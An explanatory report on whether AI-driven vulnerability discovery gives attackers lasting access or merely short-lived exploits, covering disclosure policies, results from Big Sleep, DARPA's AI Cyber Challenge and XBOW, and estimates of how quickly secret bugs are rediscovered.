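# Whether automated vulnerability discovery yields durable access or gets patched away

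## What durable access means and the argument that it gets patched away

Automated vulnerability discovery uses programs to search other programs for flaws that an intruder could exploit. For years it mostly meant fuzzing, which feeds a program many varied inputs to try to crash it. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, an April 2026 post by the maker of the Firefox browser, describes a newer method in which AI models read source code and reason about it, which computers could not do a few months earlier. Attackers and defenders can both use such models, and security researchers disagree about what attackers will gain from them. Attackers have durable access if they can enter other people's computers, or remain inside them, for months or years. Otherwise, their access is brief and ends once somebody notices the flaw and repairs it.

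### From a coding error to a foothold

A hypothetical accounting firm with forty employees keeps its clients' records on a server in its office. The server runs a file-sharing program, bought from a software company, that lets clients send in documents over the internet. Years ago, one of the software company's programmers left out a check, so under rare conditions the program treats an uploaded file as instructions and carries them out.

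Most coding errors are only a nuisance, but this one is a vulnerability because it lets a stranger do something the software should forbid. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, reproduces broader definitions from NIST, the US standards agency, in its guide. Those definitions also cover weak procedures and internal controls, such as an office where everyone shares one password. Here "vulnerability" refers only to flaws in software, and "bug" means the same thing.

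An attacker can use a vulnerability only after somebody finds it and writes an exploit, a method or program that uses the flaw to produce an effect on a real system. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) lists effects such as reaching other parts of a system, running the intruder's own code, and acting as an administrator. An attack sometimes needs more than one bug. For example, Firefox runs each website in its own isolated process, so attackers try to combine a bug in the code that draws the page with a second bug in the isolation mechanism. If the developer fixes either bug, the combination stops working until the attacker finds a replacement.

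The next step is the break-in, which Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* treats as a different skill from writing the exploit. An attacker can develop an exploit offline, on their own copy of the program, but has to break in on a live network that belongs to someone else.

Once inside the accounting firm's server, the intruder looks for a foothold, a way to keep access that doesn't depend on the bug. They might copy an administrator's password, create an extra account or leave behind a hidden program. MITRE's *Persistence*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack and defence techniques, describes the aim as keeping access despite restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions.

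### Four things that can last or lapse

Suppose the attacker finds the bug in January, breaks into the server in February and copies the administrator's password. In May a security researcher independently finds the same bug, which is called rediscovery, and tells the software company. The company releases a fix, or patch, in July. The accounting firm has no IT staff, only a contractor who visits now and then and who installs the patch in October. Nobody changes the administrator's password until the following March.

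The bug stayed secret for four months, until the researcher reported it in May. It remained a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability with no available fix, until July.

From July the bug was an n-day, meaning it was publicly known or fixed but still open on every machine without the patch. The accounting firm therefore stayed exposed for several months after the bug stopped being secret. In one respect its exposure got worse, because only one attacker had known about the bug in June, but by August anyone could compare the old and new versions of the program and work out what the company had repaired. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) describes a real case, the Log4Shell bug in a widely used piece of open-source software. The software's developers had a patch ready when they announced the bug in December 2021, but many vulnerable systems were still online four months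 later.

The foothold followed a third timetable. The copied password worked for thirteen months, including five after the firm installed the patch. If the firm had changed all its passwords in April, the intruder would have lost the foothold but kept the bug, and could have used it to get back in the same afternoon.

Last, there is the attacker's ability to find the next bug. If they discover a flaw in the firm's backup software in November, the sequence starts again, and the patch for the file-sharing program doesn't protect the firm. This ability belongs to the attacker, not to any one machine. It fades if software comes to have fewer bugs, or if defenders acquire equally good tools and find the bugs first.

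### How a bug gets reported and fixed

In May the researcher followed a standard process called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the bug privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the details are published afterwards. After receiving the report, the maker triages it, which means checking whether it is real, whether it is a security matter and how serious it is. Once published, the bug usually gets an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* uses "coordinated disclosure" only for cases where finder and maker negotiate the publication date, and "responsible disclosure" for cases where the finder imposes one. Common usage is looser, and many policies called coordinated disclosure set a fixed deadline, most often 90 days.

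The deadline exists because makers were slow to fix bugs without it. Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero (2019), explains that its researchers had spent over a decade letting makers choose the date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. These delays could leave users exposed, because the team had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same bugs. Under the deadline, the team had published only 95 of 2,131 bugs before a patch reached users, as of July 2025.

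Project Zero has defended publishing unfixed bugs on the grounds that its reports typically describe one link of a longer chain, and an attacker skilled enough to build the rest could usually have managed without the report. That defence is weaker when AI makes exploits easy to write. In November 2026 the team rewrote its policy. One reason, Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure*, is that attackers can now work out a bug from its patch almost at once, so it is reasonable, though imperfect, to assume no delay between patch and exploitation. The team used to wait 30 days after a timely fix before publishing details, so that users could install it, but has dropped that wait. Details now appear 90 days after the report whether or not a fix exists, falling to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. The reduction is gradual because vendors warned that a sudden one would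 expose users to bugs still being fixed, and might lead some companies to give up on the deadline altogether.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets shorter deadlines. For reports from January 2027, the AI company will allow 30 days for serious bugs and 45 for others, arguing that a 90-day window made sense only while a bug could be expected to stay private for months. It will still withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch. Google's team and Anthropic therefore agree that bugs now stay secret for less time, but they differ over whether withholding the details still gives users any extra time.

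They also leave open who should learn about a bug before its patch is released. Project Zero by default doesn't share reports with third parties, because it has seen leaks and slower patches when others did. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, describes an OpenAI proposal to share critical bugs in widely used software more broadly before release. Maintainers, the people responsible for a piece of software and often unpaid volunteers, would first confirm the bug and build a fix with outside help. Selected distributors, hosting companies and security firms would be told next, followed by governments and a wider group of operators, all before the patch ships. This would give more people time to prepare, but it would also increase the number who could leak the bug.

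### Hosted and shipped software

The accounting firm had trouble between July and October because it ran its own copy of the program. If it had rented the same service on the software company's computers, the software company could have fixed the bug for every customer at once in July. The firm would have had nothing to install, and outsiders would have had no new version to compare with the old one.

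Shipped software works differently because customers run it on their own machines. Lohn and Jackson point out that the time needed to write a patch is the same for all potential victims, but the time needed to install it varies. Security people call the delay between a fix's release and its installation the patch gap. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, describes an earlier delay. A phone may contain a driver, software that operates one of its chips, written by the chip's maker. When the chip maker fixes the driver, the phone maker still has to include the fix in its own update before the phone's owner can install it.

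Hosted and shipped software overlap in practice because hosted services run on shipped components. A company that hosts websites has to update its copy of the web server like anybody else. A hosted service also keeps many customers on one system, so an intruder who gets in before the flaw is patched may reach all of them.

### The argument in six premises

The argument that access will be brief rests on repairs being permanent. Security technologist Bruce Schneier writes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) that when defenders find an exploitable bug, they can patch it and deny it to attackers for good. About a year and a half earlier, in *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities* (2024), he imagined AI tools removing every easily found bug before software ships. Old code would stay vulnerable for a while, but the problem would eventually disappear. In April 2026, just after repairing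 271 vulnerabilities that an Anthropic model found in Firefox, Mozilla said that the defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all.

The theory behind this predates the tools. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models the expected success of an attack as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, and examines how it changes when both grow in step. In its models of invasions and of attacks through undiscovered bugs, growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a wall along half a border is of little use because the enemy can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful.

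Simple arithmetic gives the same shape for bugs. Chauvin counts an attacker's arsenal as the bugs the attacker has found minus those the defender has found too. If a program has 100 bugs and each side independently finds a share p of them, the attacker is left with 100 × p × (1 − p) on average. That is 9 bugs if both sides find a tenth, 25 if they find half, 9 again if they find nine tenths, and zero if they find everything. As both sides' tools improve, the attacker's arsenal therefore grows before it shrinks. Independence is a pessimistic assumption, because two parties who search the same code with the same AI model will tend to find the same bugs, which favours the defender.

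The arithmetic counts a bug as gone once the defender has found it, which leaves out everything that happened to the accounting firm after May. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but on the assumption that they can patch bugs and get the patches to users quickly. The full argument rests on six premises.

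1. Defenders find the bugs that attackers hold. Where they don't, nobody sends a report and no fix follows, and the intruder in the example could return to the server for years. Schneier expects attackers to go looking for bugs that only they can find. They could then use them sparingly to avoid notice, or against as many targets as possible before a patch arrives.

2. Makers fix the bugs that defenders find. A report waiting in a queue protects nobody, and a company that has closed down will never read it. Once the deadline passes, the finder may publish anyway, and a bug that one attacker knew becomes common knowledge. Schneier is less confident that AI will repair bugs as easily as it finds them, since a repair often takes broader testing and a better understanding of the program.

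3. Users install the fix in time, which means before an attacker reaches their particular machine. When they are late, access outlasts secrecy, but only on the machines that lag. That is good enough for a criminal who will take any victim and much less use to a spy who wants one well-run bank. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call the laggards trailing-edge organisations: firms that spent little on security because they did not expect anyone to bother attacking them.

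4. Closing the bug ends the access. This fails whenever the intruder has already built a foothold, as with the copied password. Faster patching then helps only by leaving less time to get in. Removing somebody who is already inside is a separate job, and the firm first has to suspect that there is somebody to remove.

5. The supply of exploitable bugs shrinks. If it does not, each patch costs the attacker no more than the search for a replacement. Murphy and Stone note that the number of bugs is finite for a fixed system, but that real systems keep changing, and even repairs can introduce new bugs. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that AI-written code could outgrow human understanding, with bugs becoming more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

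6. No attacker keeps a lasting lead in finding bugs. The supply could shrink for everyone else and still be ample for one party with a better model or more computing power. Mozilla's own reasoning shows why this matters. It holds that a gap between the bugs machines can find and the bugs humans can find favours the attacker, and a gap between the attacker's machine and the defender's would do the same. An attacker with such a lead could lose every individual bug to a patch and still get in, each time through one that the defenders' tools had missed.

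## What automated bug finders have achieved

Defenders can report only the bugs they find, so the first premise depends on how good their tools are. The newest tools are AI agents, which are language models connected to other programs. An agent can repeatedly open files, run code and act on the results without a person approving each step.

### How an AI bug finder works

In October 2024, Big Sleep, an agent built by Project Zero and the AI lab Google DeepMind, reported its first bug in widely used software, the open-source database engine SQLite. Project Zero (2024) published extracts from the agent's log that clearly show its method.

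The researchers gave Big Sleep a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes still in the code. They chose this task because attackers kept exploiting close relatives of bugs that developers had already patched. Big Sleep read the surrounding code and formed a hypothesis about what might go wrong. Its first test failed because it needed an add-on that the researchers' copy of SQLite lacked. The agent searched the code for a substitute and ran a new test, which crashed the program through a slightly different bug than the one it had hypothesized. Its account of the problem had been vague, but after the crash it traced the cause and wrote a summary that was almost ready to send. SQLite's developers fixed the bug the same day, before it reached an official release.

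Other AI bug finders work in much the same order. Some also write a patch, rebuild the program and rerun the test to see whether the crash is gone.

A language model can write a persuasive report about a bug that doesn't exist, so an input that crashes the program is useful evidence. A maintainer can run it to confirm the crash. Websites seldom crash under attack, so XBOW, a company whose agents test web applications, needs other evidence. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes automated checks called validators. For example, one common type of bug lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. When an agent reports such a bug, a validator opens the page in an automated browser and checks whether the script ran.

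Some validators use a language model and others are ordinary programs. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who works at XBOW and teaches at New York University, credits the ordinary programs for the company's success. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, he warns against relying on a language model to confirm that a vulnerability exists.

Unchecked reports take up a lot of staff time at the companies that receive them. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) describes how Apple limited open reports in August 2026 after unvalidated AI findings filled its review queue. The limit raised concerns that credible reports would have to wait too.

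The need for a check also affects which bugs the agents find. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd, says the agents' finds vary widely in severity but are all fairly easy to test for and to confirm by program. A bug is harder for an agent to find when exploiting it gives no clear sign of success, however much damage the bug could do.

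### Big Sleep from 2024 to 2026

Project Zero's researchers tried to find the SQLite bug again with a standard fuzzer and failed after 150 hours of processor time. They still thought a fuzzer built for a particular program would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep.

Google's first published batch from Big Sleep contained 20 bugs in open-source software, including the media tools FFmpeg and ImageMagick, according to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*. A Google spokesperson quoted by Dataconomy said that the agent found and reproduced each bug without help, and that a human expert checked the reports before Google sent them. By July 2025, Big Sleep had also found an SQLite bug that only attackers knew about, according to *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025).

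Since April 2026, Big Sleep has reviewed new code every day in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs inside web pages. Google also tests V8 with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer designed for this kind of software. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares six months of results from both. Big Sleep filed 441 reports and Fuzzilli 316, but many of Big Sleep's early reports concerned configuration mistakes with little effect on security. Fuzzilli had more reports labelled as vulnerabilities, 178 to Big Sleep's 95. After removing duplicates and behaviour the developers had intended from those totals, and keeping only reports that led to at least one fix, Groß counted 45 vulnerabilities for Big Sleep and 37 for Fuzzilli.

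About one in ten of Big Sleep's reports led to a fixed vulnerability. That is a good result on V8, which Google had already tested heavily with a specialised fuzzer. Groß doesn't give a cost per bug because Google hasn't tuned either system to reduce it.

The two tools often found different bugs. Their finds in Chrome's bug tracker overlapped by 25%, though this way of counting tends to miss matches. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60%. Even at 60% overlap, a defender who runs only one of these tools leaves many bugs that an attacker could find with the other.

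Old bugs are as useful to an attacker as new ones. In early 2026 Chrome's security team ran a different agent, using Google's Gemini model, across the rest of the browser. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes one bug it found, which had been in the code for more than 13 years, so anyone who discovered it early could have kept using it for a decade. An attacker who had already taken over the part of Chrome that draws web pages could have used the bug to read files on the user's computer.

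### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Google chose the targets and definitions for its own figures, but outside organisers chose them for the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Entrants built systems to find and patch bugs without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final using the teams' code and the organisers' records. Its lead author is at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. The organisers planted bugs in real open-source programs. They made most of the bugs by hand, modelling them on past ones, so that the language models couldn't recall the answers from their training. The systems had to search an entire program in some tasks and only a recent change in others. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language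 model credit, and its system ran unattended for about 143 hours. A patch could earn three times as many points as an input that triggered the bug, and both earned fewer points the later they were submitted.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing systems worked through 54 million lines of code, found 54 planted bugs and patched 43 of them. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent an average of about $152 per competition task, which is not the same as the cost per successful repair.

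In the final of DARPA's competition, the seven systems together found 86% of the 63 planted bugs and patched 68%. A bug counts as found if any one system found it. Rates of 77% and 61% are also in circulation because DARPA first announced that it had planted 70 bugs. The 43 patches are 68% of the bugs planted and 80% of the bugs found, though DARPA loosely describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities identified. At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% of the planted bugs and patched 25%.

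The systems also found 18 real bugs that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. The program's maintainers independently found and fixed one of the 18 at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real bugs in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

Reliability mattered more than cleverness in the ranking. Team Atlanta won with 393 points, against 219 for Trail of Bits and 211 for Theori, largely because its system kept running while the other two stopped partway through. Theori would have come second without its penalties for wrong submissions. Zhang and colleagues tried simpler tools on the same 63 bugs under ideal conditions, where an ordinary fuzzer found 34 and two basic AI patching agents repaired 31 and 33. They conclude that a system that merely applied such methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

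The language models helped, because the finalists found 22 planted bugs that the fuzzer missed. Some of these could be triggered only by an input in a complicated file format, which a fuzzer is unlikely to produce by chance. Most of the 22 were in tasks that pointed the system to a recent change, which is easier to search than an entire program.

The patching results need more caution. The two basic agents wrote many patches that passed every automatic test, meaning that the program still built, the crash was gone and the existing tests still worked. Human reviewers rejected 38% of these patches from one agent and 46% from the other. Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause, some closed one route to the bug and left another open, and a few introduced new bugs. The finalists' systems mostly did better. The winner's patches were right 84% of the time, though two other teams' were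 right less than a third of the time. The basic agents used a language model from early 2025, so the error rates may well be lower now. But a wrong patch that passes its tests weakens the "patched away" argument, because people treat the bug as fixed while an attacker may still be able to use it.

DARPA then offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that when this follow-up ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and earned $830,000. The teams first had to adapt their systems, for example to write reports for people instead of data for a scoring program.

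Critical infrastructure operators were harder to reach than open-source maintainers, and Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five operators. Some didn't see how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others wanted the help but couldn't get permission. Operators may still benefit indirectly, because their suppliers' products include open-source components.

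### XBOW on the HackerOne leaderboard

In the DARPA contest, teams had the source code and knew that most programs contained planted bugs. A bug bounty is closer to an attacker's situation. Companies invite outsiders to test their systems, often without showing them the code, and pay for valid reports. HackerOne runs bounties for many companies and ranks the participants. In June 2025 XBOW announced that its system had reached the top of the US ranking, the first time an autonomous tester had done so.

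XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Companies had resolved 130 of the bugs and accepted another 303 as valid, but hadn't fixed most of those. Together, these 433 confirmed bugs made up about 41% of the reports. Another 158 reports were waiting for a decision, 208 were duplicates, 209 were "informative", often because the programme's rules excluded that type of bug, and 36 didn't apply. XBOW also claims in its announcement that the companies confirmed every submission, which doesn't fit its own figures. NYU's notice lists 285 vulnerabilities found by the system, perhaps because it covers a shorter period or a narrower category.

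If "duplicate" has its usual meaning here, somebody had already reported the same bug in about a fifth of cases. An attacker holding one of those bugs would have risked losing it to a patch even without XBOW.

People did a good deal of work around XBOW's system, which the company describes as needing no human input. They helped interpret each programme's rules and built a scoring system to pick promising targets. Founder Oege de Moor told CyberScoop that a person gives the system a web address, and sometimes a login, before it starts. XBOW's security staff reviewed every report before sending it, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. One programme removed XBOW because its rules didn't allow automatic scanners. Even with the validators, the rate of false findings was up to 10%, depending on the type of bug, according to de Moor.

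Critics objected that a high rank could just reflect many minor bugs. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins said that tools like XBOW excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. HackerOne scores bugs from 1 to 50 for impact, and XBOW's score of around 17 suggested that its bugs were mostly of low or medium severity. The companies that received the reports rated the bugs as somewhat more severe, classing a third (296 of 885 classified bugs) as high or critical in the 90 days before the announcement. Some also complained that it was unfair for XBOW, a funded company, to compete with individuals, and HackerOne responded by ranking companies separately. De Moor disputed that the bugs were superficial but acknowledged that the system cost more to run than it earned.

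The objection about minor bugs is much weaker now. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes how XBOW combined three previously unknown Chrome bugs into one exploit in August 2026. The exploit ran the attacker's code on a Windows computer as soon as the user opened a web page. Google paid its maximum reward of $250,000.

Dolan-Gavitt built the exploit in six days, spending about $40,000 on AI agents that ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. The agents searched the code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts, while XBOW's researchers chose targets, questioned the results and decided which parts to combine. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that a similar exploit used to take four people six to nine months. The six days and $40,000 exclude months of preparation, including two months spent on the company's first such exploit.

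Google's wider data suggest that AI tools other than XBOW also find serious vulnerabilities. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a Google analysis in which AI-discovered vulnerabilities were more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine.

### AI in bug bounties since XBOW's rise

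HackerOne began counting reports from fully autonomous agents in 2025. HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* lists more than 1,100 such reports, nearly half of them valid. HackerOne (2025) gives the number of valid reports as over 560.

Counting only the bugs that AI agents find now misses most of the change, because human researchers use AI too. Wordfence, which runs a bounty for bugs in the WordPress website software, asks researchers whether they used AI in any form. Its *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that they had in 16% of reports in late November 2025 and about 66% by April 2026. Researchers report this themselves, and "any form" could range from tidying up the wording to doing the entire search.

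The increase hasn't made human researchers redundant. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, Kara Sprague told Zorz (2026) that payments to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Sprague finds AI good at familiar types of bugs but less reliable where the weakness depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that customers can abuse. In such cases the program may do exactly what its developers intended, so an agent has no crash to look for. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 72% of researchers named these business-logic bugs as their fastest-growing category. Sprague declined to predict how long the human advantage would last. HackerOne makes its money by connecting companies with human researchers, so its commercial interest could color her assessment of AI, but it is a less likely explanation for the rise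 in payments.

Sources disagree about whether the quality of bug reports is declining. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague says that reports rose 76% in a year while the valid share held steady, which is hard to reconcile with Apple's experience. Both could be true if careless reporters focus on a few famous companies. Even with a steady valid share, the increase in reports means many more real bugs to fix. According to HackerOne (2026), the number of valid reports still open rose 131% between 2024 and 2026, although companies resolved critical ones much faster.

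### How close these results come to a break-in

An AI tool's findings are unproven until someone confirms them. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes a tool from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, that produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months. Only 12 had CVE entries, with about a dozen more on the way. The low CVE count makes the tool look less accurate than it is, because the tool also searches private code, which often doesn't qualify for a CVE. In one investigation of stolen company code, it found over 100 verified, serious bugs in two days.

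Even the largest totals count confirmed vulnerabilities, not working exploits. For example, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities by October 2026.

| Result | Furthest step shown | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep on V8, 2026 | Confirmed vulnerability | Developers fixed 45 |
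| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | Confirmed vulnerability | Test inputs triggered 54 planted bugs and at least 18 real ones |
| Follow-up to the challenge, 2026 | Confirmed vulnerability | Teams found 83 in real software |
| XBOW's bounty reports, 2025 | Limited exploits on live systems, with permission | Companies accepted 433 reports |
| XBOW's Chrome exploit, 2026 | Working exploit | It ran code on a Windows computer |

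None of these results shows a break-in at an unwilling target. XBOW's bounty work came closest, because its agents tested live systems from outside. But the companies had invited the tests, and the validator only ran a harmless script, which didn't require evading security staff or reaching the accounts department's systems. XBOW says nobody used the Chrome exploit against real users.

The Chrome exploit was also short-lived. XBOW finished it on August 7, and Google released a fix for one of the three bugs on August 25. For anyone who updated and restarted Chrome that day, the exploit worked for at most 18 days.

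The exploit might have lasted much longer if a criminal had held it, because a criminal wouldn't have told Google. Even so, one version nearly failed before XBOW could submit it, because Google already knew about one of the bugs. XBOW had spare bugs ready and used one of them instead.

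## How long a secret bug stays secret

Like XBOW with its Chrome exploit, an attacker with a secret bug can lose it at any time if somebody else finds it. The first premise, that defenders find the bugs attackers hold, depends on the size of that risk, which is hard to measure because attackers don't publish lists of what they have. Two studies from 2017 estimated it from opposite sides, and their yearly rates differ by a factor of roughly two to four.

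### Two studies from before AI bug finders

RAND studied 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, a set close to an attacker's own list. They came from a private group that writes exploits, many of which governments use. Three analysts used the group's files to establish when it had found each bug, then spent 30 to 45 minutes per bug searching public databases and mailing lists for signs that anyone else had found it.

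RAND estimated that exploits stay secret for an average of 6.9 years, based on the 127 that had usable dates and were either still secret or publicly exposed. A quarter were exposed within about a year and a half, half within about five years, and a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half. RAND also tested whether features such as the type of mistake or whether outsiders could read the program's source code predicted how long a bug stayed secret. None made a statistically significant difference, but so few of the exploits had been exposed that RAND could easily have missed one that did.

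RAND also counted the share of the group's stockpile that became public each year. The median was 5.76%, the source of the often-quoted rate of about 5.7%. That is less than half the rate implied by an average life of 6.9 years, which is about 13.5% a year. The two calculations cover different sets of exploits, and a median isn't affected by how bad the worst years were. The 5.7% is therefore best read as the low end of what RAND's data support.

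*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used defenders' records. It examined 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, that people had reported in four open-source products. A second, independent party had also reported 12.7% of them, with rates of 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for the two browsers, partly because it included duplicates that Google's own testing system had filed automatically.

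Much of the gap between the two studies comes from their samples. RAND took its exploits from a skilled team that had picked bugs worth weeks of further work, and compared them with bugs the public had found. Herr and colleagues counted whatever bugs people chose to report, and bugs that are easy for one person to find are easy for others to find too. Bug bounties also draw many people to the same products. Data from the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd fit this explanation, with users reporting 16.9% of the most severe bugs more than once, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

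Other differences suggest that the higher rates are still too low. Herr and colleagues could see a second discovery only if it came before the patch, because hardly anyone reports a bug that the developers have already fixed. More than 60% of the second reports for Chrome and Android arrived within a month of the first. Developers don't patch an attacker's secret bug because they don't know about it, so other people have years to find it. Poor record-keeping also hides some second discoveries. Two teams found Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

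RAND could not tell whether a second government had found one of the bugs and kept quiet, so it would have counted such a bug as still secret. This is the right way to count for the first premise, because a bug is no closer to a patch when two attackers hold it than when one does.

### From a yearly rate to a lifetime

Suppose the risk of rediscovery never changes. The chance that a bug is still secret after t years is then

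S(t) = exp(−λt)

where λ is the rate of rediscovery per year. If outsiders have a chance p of finding the bug within a year, λ equals −ln(1 − p). The half-life, the time by which half of a large stockpile has become known, is ln 2 divided by λ, or about 0.69/λ.

With RAND's yearly chance of 5.7%, λ is about 0.059 and the half-life is about 12 years. If AI tools raised that chance to 50%, λ would be 0.69 and the half-life would be one year.

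| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Half-life | Secret after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's median year) | 12 years | 94% | 84% | 75% |
| 13.5% (implied by RAND's average life) | 4.8 years | 87% | 65% | 48% |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 1 year | 50% | 13% | 3% |

The 12-year figure accounts only for rediscovery. Developers also remove bugs by accident when they rewrite code for other reasons. This had happened to about 10% of RAND's exploits, which still worked on older versions of the software. Exploit writers told RAND that they usually lost exploits this way, but security patches had ended three times as many of the exploits in RAND's data.

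When an exploit combines several bugs, their rates add up if the risks are independent. An exploit that needs three bugs, as XBOW's did, has a half-life of about four years at RAND's rate and four months at the hypothetical rate, unless the attacker has spare bugs.

RAND chose the constant-rate model because it fitted the data. With an average life of 6.9 years, the model predicts that half the exploits die within 4.8 years, close to the 5.1 years RAND observed. It is less accurate early on, predicting that the first quarter die within two years, when they actually died within a year and a half.

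That early discrepancy could become much larger with AI. Suppose half the bugs in a stockpile are easy, with a 90% chance of rediscovery each year, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. After one year the attacker has lost half the stockpile, as in the last row of the table. Losses then slow because nearly all the remaining bugs are hard. After five years the attacker still has 30% of the stockpile, compared with 3% under a constant rate of 50% a year. A wave of rediscoveries after the release of a better AI model therefore doesn't show that the remaining bugs will be rediscovered at the same rate.

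### Whether AI models find the same bugs

An attacker and a defender who search the same program with different AI models may find different bugs. According to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), the security company Echo tested this in November 2026 by running three models on the same three widely used open-source projects. The models were Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model that anyone can download. They produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false alarms and behaviour that the developers had documented, 121 distinct potential issues remained. Of these, 100 appeared in only one model's findings, 20 appeared in two models' findings, and one appeared in all three.

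Echo's headline figure of one in 121 understates the overlap for an attacker, who loses the bug if *any* defender finds it. A better measure counts each model's list separately. The three lists together have 100 + (20 × 2) + (1 × 3) = 143 entries, and 43 of those also appear on another model's list. An attacker holding a random entry would therefore have a 30% chance that at least one of the other two models had found it. That rate is well above the overall rate in either 2017 study, and it comes from a single round of searching.

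Echo has a commercial interest in a low overlap because it sells a service that runs several models. Its figures also include many unconfirmed findings. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo tested 55 findings that the models had rated high or critical and confirmed 31 at high severity. False alarms that passed Echo's filter would probably lower the overlap, since two models are less likely to report the same false bug than the same real one. But models do sometimes make the same mistake. Echo's filter rejected seven of the eight findings that all three models initially reported.

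Some of the disagreement may also be chance, because a model doesn't find the same bugs every time. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) describes an experiment in which each of four models ran twice on the same code. Depending on the model, between 35% and 83% of the confirmed bugs turned up in both runs. A defender who used the same model as the attacker could therefore still miss the attacker's bug on the first try.

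A larger experiment, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), comes from AISLE, another company that sells AI bug finding. It tested whether ten inexpensive models could find 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's system had already found in real projects, including OpenSSL and the download tool curl. Each model had four attempts. On average, one attempt found 68% as many bugs as four did. The best model found 65 of the 95 in four attempts, and one attempt by each of the four best models would find about 68, only a few more. Using several models could save money, though. Twelve attempts split among three cheap models found 70 bugs for $66, while the best model's four attempts cost $128.

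These models had an easier task than the one in Echo's test, because Simecek and colleagues told them which files to read. In a real search, a model also has to decide where to look. Two models that would both recognise a bug if they saw it may not both open the file that contains it, which could account for part of the low overlap in Echo's test.

Simecek and colleagues also found that some bugs were much harder to find than others. When given background notes on the code, all ten models found the same 21 bugs and missed another 11. If every bug had been equally hard and the models' successes independent, the expected number in either group would have been less than one. Most of the 21 were in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP. Nine of the 11 were in C, the language of much of the software that runs the internet. An attacker would soon lose the use of a bug from the first group,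 but could keep using one from the second until defenders used something better than a cheap model.

Earlier models showed a similar pattern. *QuiLL* (2025) reports a strong overlap in the known vulnerabilities that different models could detect and explain, as well as several that none of them could. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran Claude models five times each on small test applications. Their reference was the output of a conventional scanner sold by their employer, Snyk. When a model found a bug on the scanner's list, it usually found it in all five runs (134 of 158 cases). Of the models' 161 other reports, 80 appeared in only one run. Some of these other reports were wrong, but at least one appears to have been a real bug that the scanner missed.

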